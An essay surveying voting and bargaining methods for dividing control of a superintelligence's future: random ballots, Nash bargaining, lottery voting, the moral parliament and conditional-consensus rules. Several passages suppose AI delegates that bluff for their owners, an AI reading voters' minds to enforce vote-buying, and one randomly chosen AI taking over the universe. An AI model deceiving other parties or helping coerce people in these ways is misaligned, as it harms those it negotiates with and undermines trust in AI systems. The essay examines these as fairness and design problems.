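Under the Nash Lottery, a wilderness supporter who made herself genuinely hate the park would get the same result as one who lied about hating it. That result is worth 0.82 instead of 0.8 by her old values, but only 0.1 by her new ones. Yudkowsky's idea of giving strong wishes more weight than weak ones would create a similar incentive for movements to intensify their members' wishes. A brain scan would detect no lie in either case, because the wishes would be real.

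Changing one's tastes can also be harmless. In the earlier market of ten people, Ben's unusual tastes got him a portion worth 6 to him, while each of the others got a portion worth 2 to them. If one of the other nine came to share Ben's tastes, she could buy two far units, which would be worth 6 by her new tastes and 2 by her old ones. She would lose nothing by either standard, and the other eight would still have portions worth 2 to them.

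A random ballot and fixed equal shares give people no strategic reason to change what they want. A new favourite affects only how that person's own share is used, or the outcome if their ballot is drawn. Under other methods, the organisers could use people's preferences from a date before anyone knew the rules, much as Drexler proposed to backdate his division of space. But this would also disregard honest changes of mind after that date.

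### Delegates that people program themselves

If each person programs a delegate to bargain for them, they can make it want more than they do. Suppose Ann wants 6 units of something. She could program her delegate to want 12 and to settle for 6 if the others give way on another issue. She would then receive a concession for giving up units she never wanted. Other delegates could inspect her delegate's code without discovering the bluff, because it really does want 12.

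The trick is risky if a random ballot decides when bargaining fails. If the official draws Ann's ballot, her delegate would take all 12 units and might sacrifice things she cares about more. A very capable delegate could avoid this risk by bluffing on her behalf while still pursuing her real wishes. Building every delegate from its owner's actual preferences would prevent people from programming in exaggerations, but the delegates would also need a bargaining procedure that doesn't reward bluffing.

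Azevedo and Budish suggest a central system that strategises on people's behalf. Everyone reports their true preferences, and the system works out the distribution of reports and plays the best strategy for each person. In a large population, under certain technical conditions, reporting honestly becomes the best policy. The system also helps people who would have played badly on their own. However, it produces the same results as skilled strategic play, so any waste in those results remains.

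### Groups and bribes

The large-population argument covers people who act separately. Suppose half the population has Ann's tastes and half has Ben's, with one near unit and one far unit for every two people, and one company supplies delegates to everyone with Ann's tastes. If the company has all its delegates claim that a far unit is worth one and a half times as much as a near unit, each customer gets a portion worth 3.17 and each person with Ben's tastes gets one worth 2.5, just as when only two people were trading. In a large market, any one customer could do better by leaving and reporting honestly, because the false claims keep the price of near units low. Her token would buy one and a quarter near units, worth 3.75 to her. The scheme therefore lasts only if customers can't leave or the company conceals its terms.

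Groups can also gain by misstating their wishes in a random ballot. For example, all ten people could agree to name the park, but each could then raise their own expected value from 0.8 to 0.82 by naming their favourite instead. A secret ballot makes such agreements hard to enforce, which protects voters from pressure but also hinders useful compromises.

Vote-buying would be a greater danger. The cautious people described earlier would trade their chance of directing the affectable universe for about 29 stars. If everyone were that cautious and owned nothing else, a buyer who already owned one galaxy could give 30 stars each to 3.3 billion people and gain a 40 per cent chance of directing everything. Giving people guaranteed shares first would make them less desperate to sell, and secret ballots would stop the buyer from checking what they had written. But an AI that could read their minds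 could check for him, unless the common limits forbade it.

Schummer studied how to assign indivisible objects along with money when one person might pay another to misreport what they want. The only methods that never let both people gain from such a bribe are those that produce the same result whatever anyone reports.

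## Is an equal share or an equal chance fairer than a vote?

A method can be hard to manipulate and still make the same people lose every time. Suppose 60 per cent of a population always want one thing, 40 per cent always want another, and they face 100 decisions. Under majority rule the larger group wins all 100. Under a random ballot it would win about 60, with a 97 per cent chance of winning between 50 and 70.

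Under majority rule, if a larger group always votes as a bloc, the smaller group's votes never change the outcome. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, imagines nine voters, five of whom always vote together. The other four get their way only when they happen to agree with the five. In a real case from 1958, the European Economic Community weighted its members' votes in a way that left Luxembourg with no voting power.

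### Lottery voting

The random ballot is also called "lottery voting", after a proposal for electing legislatures in *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* (Amar, 1984). Each district would draw one ballot and elect the candidate on it. At the time, Black Americans made up about 12 per cent of the US population and about 1 per cent of its elected officials. Amar attributed this gap to the voting rules, under which a group with a tenth of the vote in every district can lose every district. Under lottery voting, a party with 5 per cent support everywhere would have about a 90 per cent chance of winning between two and eight seats out of 100, and less than a 1 per cent chance of winning none.

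Saunders applies the method to decisions themselves. In one of his examples, three quarters of a society care only about material goods, a quarter care about beauty and the environment, and the two groups disagree over four decisions. The larger group wins all four under majority rule. If officials tossed a coin each time, each group would win two on average, which seems too many for a quarter of the population. Under a random ballot, the smaller group would win one on average.

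Majority rule lets people get their way more often in total, but a random ballot gives everyone a chance to do so. If five people outvote three on eight decisions, each of the five gets their way eight times, for a total of 40, and the other three never do. Under a random ballot, the five would on average get their way on five decisions and the three on the other three, for a total of 34.

Neither writer's argument supports a single draw over everything a superintelligence does. Amar rejects lottery voting for governors because one person can't represent a cross-section of the public. An eccentric governor could paralyse a state, while one eccentric among fifty legislators would do little harm. He also rejects it for individual bills, because the losers could resubmit theirs the next day for another draw. Amar (1995) again relied on the law of averages across many districts when he returned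 to the idea in *Lottery Voting*. Saunders thinks the method suits lasting conflicts of interest in which no option is terrible, and that it is easier to justify when people trust one another and the stakes are fairly small. A permanent instruction to a superintelligence looks much more like an all-powerful governor than like one legislator among fifty. The series of separate draws described earlier would come closer to what both writers had in mind.

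Amar also worried that people would vote for themselves in the hope of winning the office. The temptation would be enormous if the prize were the whole future. If all 8.3 billion people wrote "give everything to me", the random ballot would become a lottery to choose a dictator. Amar suggested excluding candidates with less than about 1 per cent of the vote, or about 83 million votes in a world ballot. But this would give people with unpopular favourites a reason to name something more popular, so the method would no longer be strategy-proof.

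### When majority rule does better

Lottery voting loses much of its appeal if different people make up the majority on different decisions. Suppose each of the 100 decisions splits people 60 to 40, but everyone has the same 60 per cent chance of being in the larger group each time. Under majority rule, each person expects to win 60 decisions. Under lottery voting, each expects to win 52, because they win 60 per cent of the time when they are in the larger group and 40 per cent when they are in the smaller one. Saunders accepts that majority rule may well be preferable in such a society.

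He is less impressed by May's theorem, which singles out majority rule when there are two options. May assumed that the votes determine the result, which excludes lotteries. The random ballot keeps much of the appeal of May's conditions, since it favours no voter or option and each extra vote for an option raises its chance of winning.

Condorcet's jury theorem supports majority rule in a different way. It assumes that a question has a right answer, that each voter is more likely than not to find it, and that voters judge independently. If each voter has a 55 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters will be right about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9 per cent of the time. A ballot drawn at random will be right 55 per cent of the time however many people vote. But if each voter has only a 45 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 101 will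 be right about 16 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the random ballot.

This is a good reason to prefer majority rule to a random ballot on questions of fact, if voters are reasonably competent. But people with a superintelligence could ask it those questions. Those who still disagreed would mostly want different things, and the theorem doesn't apply to a conflict between people who want gardens and people who want archives. It might apply to moral questions if these have right answers, although voters who had all taken advice from the same AI would no longer be judging independently.

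The philosopher David Estlund and others argue that fairness alone can't explain why a group should vote, because tossing a coin between the options is also fair, yet it ignores what people think. Saunders agrees, but points out that a random ballot can only pick an option that somebody chose, presumably for a reason, and that persuading more people raises an option's chances.

Still, the random ballot responds only loosely to reasons. If a debate moves opinion from an even split to 75 per cent for one side, the other side keeps a one-in-four chance of winning. Majority rule can also fail to respond to reasons. If a debate raises a minority's support from 10 to 40 per cent, the minority has probably had the better arguments, but it still loses.

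### Claims and their strength

The philosopher John Broome gave a more general account of fair lotteries in his 1990 essay "Fairness". On his view, you have a claim to a good when someone owes it to you. A good reason for you to have it is not enough. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that claims create two requirements, that people satisfy them and that they do so in proportion to the claims' strength. Only the second requirement is a matter of fairness.

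If Ann and Ben have equal claims to ten units, giving them five each is perfectly fair. If Ann's claim is one and a half times as strong, she should have six and he should have four. If they have equal claims to an indivisible island, giving it to either one treats the other unfairly. A coin toss is fairer because it gives them equal chances, but one still ends up with nothing. Perfect fairness would mean withholding the island from both. Broome thinks the benefit of using a good can outweigh this loss of fairness, in which case a lottery is the second-best solution.

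Broome's theory favours shares over chances when people can divide the resources, because a share satisfies part of a claim and a chance is only a substitute. The theory also explains why rivals sometimes prefer that nobody wins. In Piller's example, two competing states would rather neither of them got a prestigious project than draw lots for it. States competing to control a superintelligence might feel the same way. According to Broome's theory, they would have a valid point about fairness, even if they were giving up enormous benefits.

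Philosophers disagree about how much a fair chance is worth as a substitute for a fair result. Broome weighs the two against each other, so either can prevail. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, argues that the fairness of the result always comes first, so fair chances matter only when the possible results are equally fair. Suppose Ann's claim to the island is slightly stronger, so that giving it to her is a slightly fairer result. Broome could still recommend a lottery weighted in her favour, but on Lazenby's view she should be given the island without a lottery.

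Another difficulty with lotteries is that new claimants can appear after the draw. *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries* discusses a case, devised by the philosopher Gerard Vong, in which two sailors fall overboard and one wins the ship's only buoy in a lottery. Before anyone throws the buoy, two more sailors fall in. Vong claims that Broome's account would require another lottery. Someone who won a distant galaxy would take millions of years to reach it, and new people would keep coming into existence during the journey. If each of them had a claim, the organisers could never treat the draw as final.

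### Does a fair chance have value in itself?

Economists encountered a similar problem in a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. He assumed that individuals and society should both maximise expected utility. He also assumed, as *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains, that two prospects are equally good overall if they are equally good for everyone. If society must also prefer whatever is better for everyone, it follows that society should maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities.

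Diamond (1967) objected in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* that this gives no weight to fair chances. Suppose Ann and Ben both want something that only one of them can have, and it is worth 1 to either.

| Policy | If the coin lands heads | If the coin lands tails | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | Ann 1, Ben 0 | Ann 1, Ben 0 | 1 |
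| Toss for it | Ann 1, Ben 0 | Ann 0, Ben 1 | 1 |

The totals are equal, so a society that follows Harsanyi has no reason to toss the coin. Diamond thought the toss was better, because otherwise Ben has no chance. He therefore rejected the assumption that society should maximise expected utility. Under that assumption, a society that doesn't mind who gets the good can't prefer a fair lottery to giving it to one person outright.

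One reply is to keep Harsanyi's assumptions and distrust the intuition. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that people's intuitions about distributing ordinary goods may be a poor guide to distributing utility. If Ann had ten houses, an eleventh would probably add less to her utility than a first would add to Ben's, so maximising total utility would mean giving the house to Ben, without any extra concern for equality. This doesn't settle the case in the table, because the good there is worth exactly as much to Ann as to Ben.

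A reply closer to Broome's theory is to describe the results more fully, so that Ben losing a fair toss counts as a different result from someone giving the good directly to Ann. If giving it directly to Ann wrongs Ben, that policy should have a lower total, and society can prefer the toss without giving up Harsanyi's assumptions. But one could protect almost any theory by adding extra considerations to the results in this way.

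But preferring a coin toss is awkward without an addition like this. If a toss is better than giving the good to Ann, then after the coin lands in her favour it seems better to toss again, and so on forever. The natural answer is that Ben has already had his chance, which means that how a result came about is part of what matters about it.

A random ballot also has public odds, unlike the duel described earlier, in which each man overrated his chances. Public odds matter because, according to Mongin and Pivato (2018), society can respect unanimous preferences both ex ante (before the outcome is known) and ex post (afterward) when people agree on the probabilities, but the two standards conflict under deeper uncertainty.

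### Should numbers settle the matter?

A coin toss is easy to defend between two people with equal claims, but harder to defend between groups of different sizes. The philosopher John Taurek suggested tossing a coin to decide whether to save one person's life or the lives of five others, so that all six had an equal chance. T. M. Scanlon replied that the additional people in the larger group could reasonably reject a procedure that gave their presence no weight, and concluded that one should save the five. A third option is a weighted lottery, which gives each group a chance in proportion to its size.

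| Procedure | Chance for each of the five | Chance for the one | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| Weighted lottery | 83% | 17% | 4.3 |
| Save the greater number | 100% | none | 5 |

Saunders (2009), in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, appeals to fairness and to Pareto improvements. One way to make such an argument is to suppose that rescuers can save either one person or a group of five, and to give each of the six a single lottery ticket. If one of the five wins, rescuers should save the other four too, because doing so makes no one worse off. Each of the five therefore benefits from five of the six tickets. A random ballot works the same way, because everyone who shares the winner's favourite option also gets it.

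Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that a coin toss is the only fair procedure, but that one should save the five without tossing because the good of saving more people outweighs fairness. Similarly, someone could accept that majority rule is unfair to a permanent minority and still want the majority to win when enough is at stake.

In the rescue, everyone stands to lose the same thing. In a vote, six people might slightly prefer gardens while three badly want archives, so giving the majority what it wants may not do the most good. Saunders thinks this makes proportional chances more reasonable in most votes than in rescues. But if the six wanted to prevent a catastrophe and the other three only wanted archives, giving the archives a chance would be very hard to justify.

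### Does everyone have an equal title to nature?

Many arguments for equal shares start from the fact that nobody made the earth or the stars. In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), Thomas Paine argued that the earth in its natural state was common property and that landowners therefore owed the community a rent. He wanted to use the rent to pay each person a lump sum at 21 and a pension from 50. The philosopher Hillel Steiner similarly argues that each person has a right to an equal share of the value of the world's natural resources.

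If nobody made something, it follows only that nobody can claim it as its maker. It might belong to nobody, or to whoever uses it first. To justify equal shares, one must add that everybody has some claim to it and that nobody's claim is stronger than anyone else's. Broome's principle then requires equal treatment.

Tideman, in *Efficient and Just Implementation of Equal Rights to Natural Opportunities*, works out what equal title would mean on Earth. People could breathe the air for free and would pay a price to catch ocean fish. They could still hold land privately, but would pay a yearly rent based on what the land would be worth in its natural state. Everyone would receive an equal part of the proceeds, which would cover the rent for someone who used only an average share of land. The scheme wouldn't cover human talent or anything people had made.

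That last distinction matters because people would have made the superintelligence but not the galaxies. Its builders might argue that a galaxy is worthless without a machine that can reach it. Tideman's treatment of cities suggests an answer. He would share out the value of urban land as a good site for a city, but let residents keep the value that comes from the existing city. By analogy, everyone would share what a galaxy is worth as a place for the AI to work, and the builders could charge for the work.

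Equal title doesn't clearly support the permanent division that Drexler wanted. Tideman holds that people in all generations have equal rights, so land rights would end when their holder died and every new child would have a claim. That arrangement sounds more like a continuing dividend. To limit the effect of population growth, he would charge countries whose populations grow faster than average for the net costs they impose on others.

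Tideman would settle some disputes by global majority rule, with each country's voting power in proportion to its population. Voters might have to decide which resources nobody may use and, when experts disagree, how much the rest are worth. A permanent minority could lose these votes too, but Tideman would also let regions secede. A region might need, for example, at least 30,000 people, with 60 per cent of them in favour. It would also have to claim no more than its share of natural resources and let anyone move out. If the 40 per cent minority lived in one region, it could secede with up to 40 per cent of the value of natural resources, which is a much stronger protection than a 40 per cent chance of winning each vote.

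### Need, disability and desert

Equal shares can be unfair when people have unequal needs. Someone with an expensive illness might spend most of her share on reaching the health that others have for free. Dworkin's auction, described earlier, can't correct this by itself, so he added an imaginary insurance market. He asked how much insurance people would buy against disability if they knew how common it was but not whether they would have it. Taxes would then fund compensation at that level.

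Whether need strengthens a claim depends on what people have a claim to. Piller discusses scarce medicine that could save either a young person or an old one. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young person's claim is stronger. If ill people have a claim to treatment, the two claims may be equal. Similarly, a claim to resources supports equal shares, but a claim to a good life supports bigger shares for people who need more to live well. Saunders (2018) argues in *Equality in the Allocation of Scarce Vaccines* that an unequal result can come from taking each person's claim seriously, so unequal shares don't necessarily mean that anyone has been partial.

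A random ballot does even less for people in need. The patient has the same chance as everyone else, and if she loses, she has to rely on the winner for treatment. Abundance makes equal shares easier to defend, since someone who owned billions of stars could easily pay for almost any cure. The objection remains serious while people are sharing only the output of the Earth and its surroundings, which may be when they most need help.

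People might also deserve different amounts. One could divide the future in proportion to the good each person had done, which would give people a reason to help make superintelligence safe. But this could also reward reckless gambles. Suppose a developer can either launch her own system, with a 10 per cent chance of saving everyone and a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, or step aside for a rival with a 15 per cent chance of success. If whoever saves everyone receives a vast share, a selfish developer may launch, because nobody will be left to punish her if she fails. Capping the reward would reduce this temptation. So would judging people by the results they should have expected, but someone would then have to make that judgement about everybody.

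### Who should pay for utilitarianism?

Utilitarians have a more basic objection: resources should go wherever they would produce the most wellbeing. An equal division among people now alive could also make those people oligarchs ruling everyone who comes later. One answer is that utilitarians can use their own share of the galaxies to create as many happy beings as they like. If they demand everybody else's galaxies too, they are refusing to cooperate, and others have good reason to refuse in return. On this view, maximising wellbeing is one project among many, like building gardens or archives.

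The utilitarian can reply that this assumes people are entitled to equal shares, which is the point in dispute. Few people would say that only abolitionists should have had to give up their slaves. Likewise, if a future child will suffer because someone wanted another thousand gardens, her suffering matters whether or not a utilitarian has the money to prevent it.

Utilitarians also argue that hardly anyone would give everything to the early generations if they didn't know whether they would live early or late. Opponents answer that they do know when they live, and that later people may be so different that it makes little sense to imagine being one of them. They add that if there is a good argument for helping future people anyway, each person's AI can explain it and that person can act on it.

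The utilitarian alternative might not help a permanent minority much. Saunders (2006) quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel's description of utilitarian equality as "a kind of majority rule", because each person's interests count once but other people's can outweigh them. Equal shares guarantee everyone something, but they let some people waste resources that others could use better. Trade could reduce that waste. If 1 per cent of people were utilitarians, and everyone else sold them nine tenths of their distant resources for something closer to home, the utilitarians could direct about 90 per cent of all distant resources without taking anything from anyone.

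### Vetoes also give everyone equal power

The principle that people should have equal power over the future isn't enough to justify choosing equal shares or equal chances over a vote. Majority rule also gives people equal power, since everyone has one vote, and so does unanimity, since everyone has one veto.

Vetoes favour the status quo, so they can be worth far more to some people than to others. Suppose one person already holds all ten units and the other nine want to divide them. All ten have the same veto, but the one person can use it to block any division and keep everything. The nine could fairly complain that their equal power was worth very little.

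Saunders notes that May himself thought people might want to favour the status quo to entrench constitutional rights. If someone proposes to harm you, a veto protects you far better than one vote or a one-in-8.3-billion chance of deciding. A veto over every plan is much harder to defend. Even if only one person in a million objected to a plan for the whole world, about 8,300 people could each block it.

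In the original ten-person case, a deadlock leaves the units unused. If all ten people have equal claims to the units, Broome's theory implies that this outcome is perfectly fair, even though it wastes them all. If everyone instead received one unit whenever the group failed to agree, the same veto would protect each person's share. So the fairness of a veto depends largely on what happens after someone uses it.

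## Can the prospect of a lottery bring people to agree?

The negotiation baseline is what each party gets if talks fail. It limits what anyone can demand, because nobody will knowingly sign a deal that is worse for them than refusing. Under a random-dictator baseline, if talks fail, a random draw picks one party, which then decides everything. If everyone prefers some compromise to that gamble, they can sign it without holding the draw.

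In the ten-person example, all ten would agree to the park if they rated it at 0.8. If they rated it at 0.5, the six garden supporters would refuse, and the other four could then improve the offer by adding a chance of gardens.

| Outcome | Each garden supporter | Each archive supporter | The wilderness supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ballot | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Park, rated 0.5 by all | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
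| 25% chance of gardens, otherwise that park | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The deal in the last row is better than the ballot for all ten. If the baseline were majority rule, the deal wouldn't attract the garden supporters, because they could refuse it and get gardens for certain.

### One AI for each person

In an online discussion in January 2010, one participant proposed using this baseline to direct a superintelligence. Programmers would build one AI for each person, with that person's utility function, and set a date on which a supervising program would pick one of the AIs at random and let it take over the universe. Until then the AIs would negotiate, and the supervisor would help enforce their agreements. If the AIs all agreed on a plan, it wouldn't matter which one the supervisor picked, because any of them would carry it out.

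This approach is attractive because nobody has to compare how strongly different people want things, as averaging everyone's utilities would require. The AIs also wouldn't need physical power while they negotiated, since they could be virtual agents that exchange offers through a restricted channel.

A critic replied that powerful people would never accept the same chance as everyone else. The proposer answered that the chances could be unequal, since bargaining from a lottery works with any chances. But the method would then lose much of its appeal, because chances that satisfied the powerful might reproduce the inequality that equal chances would remove.

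Equal chances in the lottery also don't guarantee equal bargaining power. Someone who would be miserable under most other people's plans has a stronger need for an agreement than someone who would be content with nearly any of them, so she may have to concede more. For the same reason, the lottery baseline gives extra leverage to people who want to harm others.

### The moral parliament

A similar idea had already appeared in work on how one person should act when unsure which moral theory is right. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, describes an imaginary parliament, an idea he developed with Toby Ord. Each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

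Bostrom has the delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote, because if the option with the most votes won, delegates for a theory with 51 per cent of the seats could ignore all the others. In his example, someone gives 90 per cent probability to egoism and 10 per cent to the view that one should maximise total happiness. The egoist delegates would mostly get their way, but they would make concessions on whatever mattered most to the others. The person might live selfishly and give part of their income to research on existential risks.

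Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop the idea and call the voting method "proportional chances voting". They avoid the name "random dictator" because the delegates bargain first, so the winning ballot may be for a compromise. In their example, Kira is choosing dinner. She gives 40 per cent probability to the view that only human welfare counts, 30 per cent to a view that also counts pigs but not clams, 10 per cent to one that counts all animals, and 20 per cent to a ban on eating pork. She would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. Under the theory she thinks most likely, she should choose the pie. The linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50 per cent. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it.

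In both versions, the delegates only believe that there will be a lottery. The parliament takes whichever option gets the most votes, so the person never ends up following a theory they find very unlikely just because its ballot was drawn. This works for imaginary delegates because we can stipulate that they don't know this. Newberry and Ord concede that members of a real parliament would realise that no lottery would be held. Delegates bargaining for real people over a superintelligence would presumably realise it too, and a majority that did would have no reason to compromise. For the prospect of a lottery to move real people to compromise, the organisers would have to be willing to hold one.

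Another difficulty is how much the parliament should decide at once. If it settles one small question at a time, a theory's representatives can't concede a question that matters little to them in return for winning a later one that matters a lot. The resulting decisions may be worse by every theory's standards than another set that was available. Deciding everything together solves this, but it is far too complicated for a person like Kira. A superintelligence might manage it, so this objection seems weaker when the question is what such an AI should do.

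According to *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Yudkowsky later adapted the parliament for CEV. In parliamentarian CEV, the delegates represent people's extrapolated wishes instead of one person's moral theories, but still negotiate as if chance will settle the vote. Changing what they represent matters because the theories one person finds plausible rarely call for hurting each other, whereas among billions of people some will want to hurt others.

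### A majority that is certain to win

The same essay gives a simple example of why one might want chance in the procedure. Suppose 51 per cent of people agree about everything, including that it would be mildly nice if the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. Any rule that always picks an option that beats every other in head-to-head votes would choose this outcome. So would a maximal lottery, which gives a majority's shared favourite a 100 per cent chance.

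Narrow majorities in ordinary politics rarely do anything like this on a whim, because the minority can resist, and even a majority that prevailed might have to fight a civil war first. A majority directing a superintelligence would face no such risk. It could act on a preference so weak that it would drop the idea if pursuing it required any sacrifice.

Under a random ballot, a majority that insists on cruelty risks losing the rest of its plan too. Suppose members of a 51% majority rate their whole plan at 1, the same plan without the cruelty at 0.99, and whatever the minority would choose at 0. If they insist on the cruelty and the talks fail, they can expect 0.51, so they would do much better to drop it and sign a deal worth 0.99.

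This protection depends on the size of the minority, and the essay notes that larger minorities could win more concessions. If 99.9 per cent of people held the cruel view with the same ratings, refusing to compromise would be worth 0.999 to them, so they would refuse. A minority of one in a thousand would need a firm rule against torture, because the prospect of a lottery wouldn't deter everyone else.

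### Why a pledge has to be conditional

Even when everyone prefers a compromise to a lottery, they may not reach it by changing their votes one at a time. In the earlier example of the park rated at 0.8, if one garden supporter names the park in a random ballot while the other nine voters name their favourites, the chance of gardens falls to 50 per cent and the park gets a 10 per cent chance. Her expected value drops from 0.6 to 0.58. The wilderness supporter would drop from 0.1 to 0.08 by doing the same, so nobody wants to switch first.

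She could instead pledge to support the park if all the others do. She gets 0.8 if nobody refuses, and she still has her 0.6 if anyone does, because her pledge then lapses. The pledge also removes the temptation to back out after everyone has signed, because withdrawing would release the other nine and bring back the lottery.

In *Some chance for consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2010) turn this pledge into a voting rule. Each person secretly fills in two ballots, one naming an acceptable compromise and the other naming their favourite. If all the compromise ballots name the same option, it wins. Otherwise an official draws one of the favourite ballots at random, and the option on it wins. People have no reason to lie about their favourite, because that ballot counts only if there is no consensus, and it then works like an ordinary random ballot.

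The rule gives the status quo no special protection. In one of their examples, six people prefer the status quo, four prefer a motion to change it, and all ten like an amended motion almost as much as their favourite. If a failed vote left things as they were, the six would block the amendment. Under this rule, blocking it would give them a 60 per cent chance of keeping the status quo and a 40 per cent chance of ending up with the original motion.

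People still have to settle on the same compromise. If five people write "park" and five write "orchard", the official draws a favourite ballot, even if all ten prefer both options to that lottery. One person switching can't fix this, because the split only becomes six to four. Heitzig and Simmons consider the case where people know one another's preferences and can coordinate in groups of any size. They prove that if some compromise is better than the lottery for everyone, the only stable results are compromises, or random choices between them, that nobody likes less than the lottery.

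They also offer a version in which people don't have to agree beforehand on one option to name. Everyone also rates all the options, and an official draws one compromise ballot. The option on it wins if everybody rates it at least as highly as the lottery. Otherwise, the official draws a favourite ballot. Rating the options honestly is safe, but people can now gain by lying about their favourites. Suppose everyone rates the park at 0.5, and the four who don't want gardens all claim to want a quarry, which the garden supporters rate at −1. The lottery is now worth 0.2 to the garden supporters instead of 0.6, so they accept the park. The organisers could catch this by checking people's stated favourites against their ratings, unless people falsified their ratings too.

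### Partial agreement

Unanimity is almost impossible in a large population. Even if each of 8.3 billion people had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, everyone would sign only about once in 4,000 attempts.

Heitzig and Simmons therefore let people say how much support a compromise needs before they will join it. In their example, six people prefer the status quo and four prefer a motion. The two compromises are an amended motion and the status quo with some monetary compensation. Nine people like both better than the lottery, but one supporter of the motion doesn't. The nine promise to accept either compromise if 90 per cent of the group does, and each names the one they prefer. An official then draws one ballot, which gives a 60 per cent chance of the status quo with compensation, a 30 per cent chance of the amended motion, and a 10 per cent chance of the original motion, the holdout's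 choice.

MaxParC, described earlier, simplifies this by treating each rating as a conditional promise. *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) explains that without the conditions, people could gain by withdrawing their approval and leaving the others to support the compromise. Suppose the garden and archive supporters all value a walled garden with a library at 0.9, and the wilderness supporter values it at 0. If the nine each rate it at 11 out of 100 on their ballots, their promises hold as long as fewer than 11 per cent of people refuse. Only the wilderness supporter refuses, which is 10 per cent, so the library garden gets a 90 per cent chance, worth 0.81 to each of the nine. If an archive supporter also withdraws, refusals reach 20 per cent and every promise lapses, which returns her to an ordinary random ballot worth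 0.3 to her.

How many people would join such a compromise depends on the options available. In their earlier paper, Heitzig and Simmons simulated populations of 1,000 voters split between two opposed clusters of opinion. On average, 58 per cent of voters preferred the broadest compromise to a random ballot when there were three options, and 79 per cent did when there were 24. Among voters who disliked risk, the share rose from 64 to 98 per cent. The populations were invented, but the results suggest that the lottery would be less likely to matter if an AI could devise many compromises.

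Heitzig and colleagues recommend considering such methods only when a group makes decisions often and none of them is momentous. A single decision about a superintelligence meets neither condition. This doesn't matter if everyone signs the agreement, because then no lottery is held. But if too many people refuse, the organisers must either hold a lottery over the whole future or admit that they were bluffing. People who expect them to back down will bargain as though there were no lottery.

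### Nash bargaining

The baseline determines which deals people will accept, but there are usually many acceptable deals. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of everyone's gains over the baseline. The Nash Lottery described earlier applies the same formula to voting, but measures gains from zero instead of from a random ballot. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) applies bargaining theory to the moral parliament.

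This makes a difference when everyone rates the park at 0.5. The Nash Lottery would give gardens a 20 per cent chance and the park an 80 per cent chance. That is worth 0.6 to each garden supporter, the same as they would expect from a random ballot, and 0.4 to each of the others. Measuring gains from the random ballot instead raises the chance of gardens to about 33 per cent, which gives garden supporters about 0.67 and the others about 0.33. Even with an equal ballot as the baseline, a large group gets a better deal because it can expect to do better in the draw.

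Economists also study a gentler baseline called conditional random dictatorship, in which the person drawn may choose any outcome that leaves the others at least as well off as they would be with no agreement. Salamanca's *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game* illustrates it with an object worth nothing to its seller and $10 to the only possible buyer. The seller, if drawn, would charge $10, and the buyer, if drawn, would pay nothing. With an even chance of being drawn, each expects to gain $5, which is also what Nash's formula gives them.

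The two methods give different results if the seller must pay a 60 per cent tax on any income above $5. She would keep only $7 of a $10 price, so the coin toss is worth $3.50 to her and $5 to the buyer. A fixed price of $5 would give them $5 each. That price is still Nash's solution, because Nash assumed that removing options nobody chose shouldn't change the result, and the tax affects only prices above $5. The dictator's lottery wastes money here, but it can still help the two parties see what an equal deal would look like.

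Hidden information can make some waste unavoidable. Suppose a seller has an object that may be of high quality, worth $5 to her and $10 to the buyer, or of low quality, worth nothing to her and $5 to him. Only she knows which. If the buyer always paid the full value of whatever quality she claimed, she would always claim high quality. One remedy is for the sale to go ahead only half the time when she claims high quality. A seller with a low-quality object then expects $5 whether she lies or tells the truth, so she has no reason to lie. But half the possible sales of high-quality objects never happen. AI delegates might avoid this loss if they could verify what the other side knows, but people would first have to give them access to that information.

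For a superintelligence, the important difference is that the conditional version would stop a winning dictator from making others worse off than they would be without any agreement. A plain random-dictator baseline has no such limit, so people may accept a bad deal because they fear who might win.

### Betting on different beliefs

Everyone can know the odds of a random ballot and still disagree about what the world is like. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that two parties who share a machine but have different beliefs will want it to settle bets between them.

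In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that the tint will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the tint is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27. Both would therefore choose the bet, even though one of them will get nothing.

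A robot that maximised a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights couldn't offer them this. If Alice's weight were below a third of the total, it would always give the cake to Bob. Between a third and two thirds it would split the cake, and above two thirds it would always choose Alice. Critch proves that if no other policy would be better for both parties, the machine must judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs and give more weight over time to whoever predicts its observations better. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees red, her weight becomes nine times his. That is more than two thirds of the total, so she gets the cake.

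Like the two duellists described earlier, Alice and Bob both expect to gain, and at least one of them is wrong. With a superintelligence, the stakes might be control of the future rather than a cake. If the robot made three independent observations of the same kind and saw red each time, Alice's weight would be 729 times Bob's. People who worried about this could limit how much of their influence they were willing to bet, but the deal would then look worse to everyone when they signed it.

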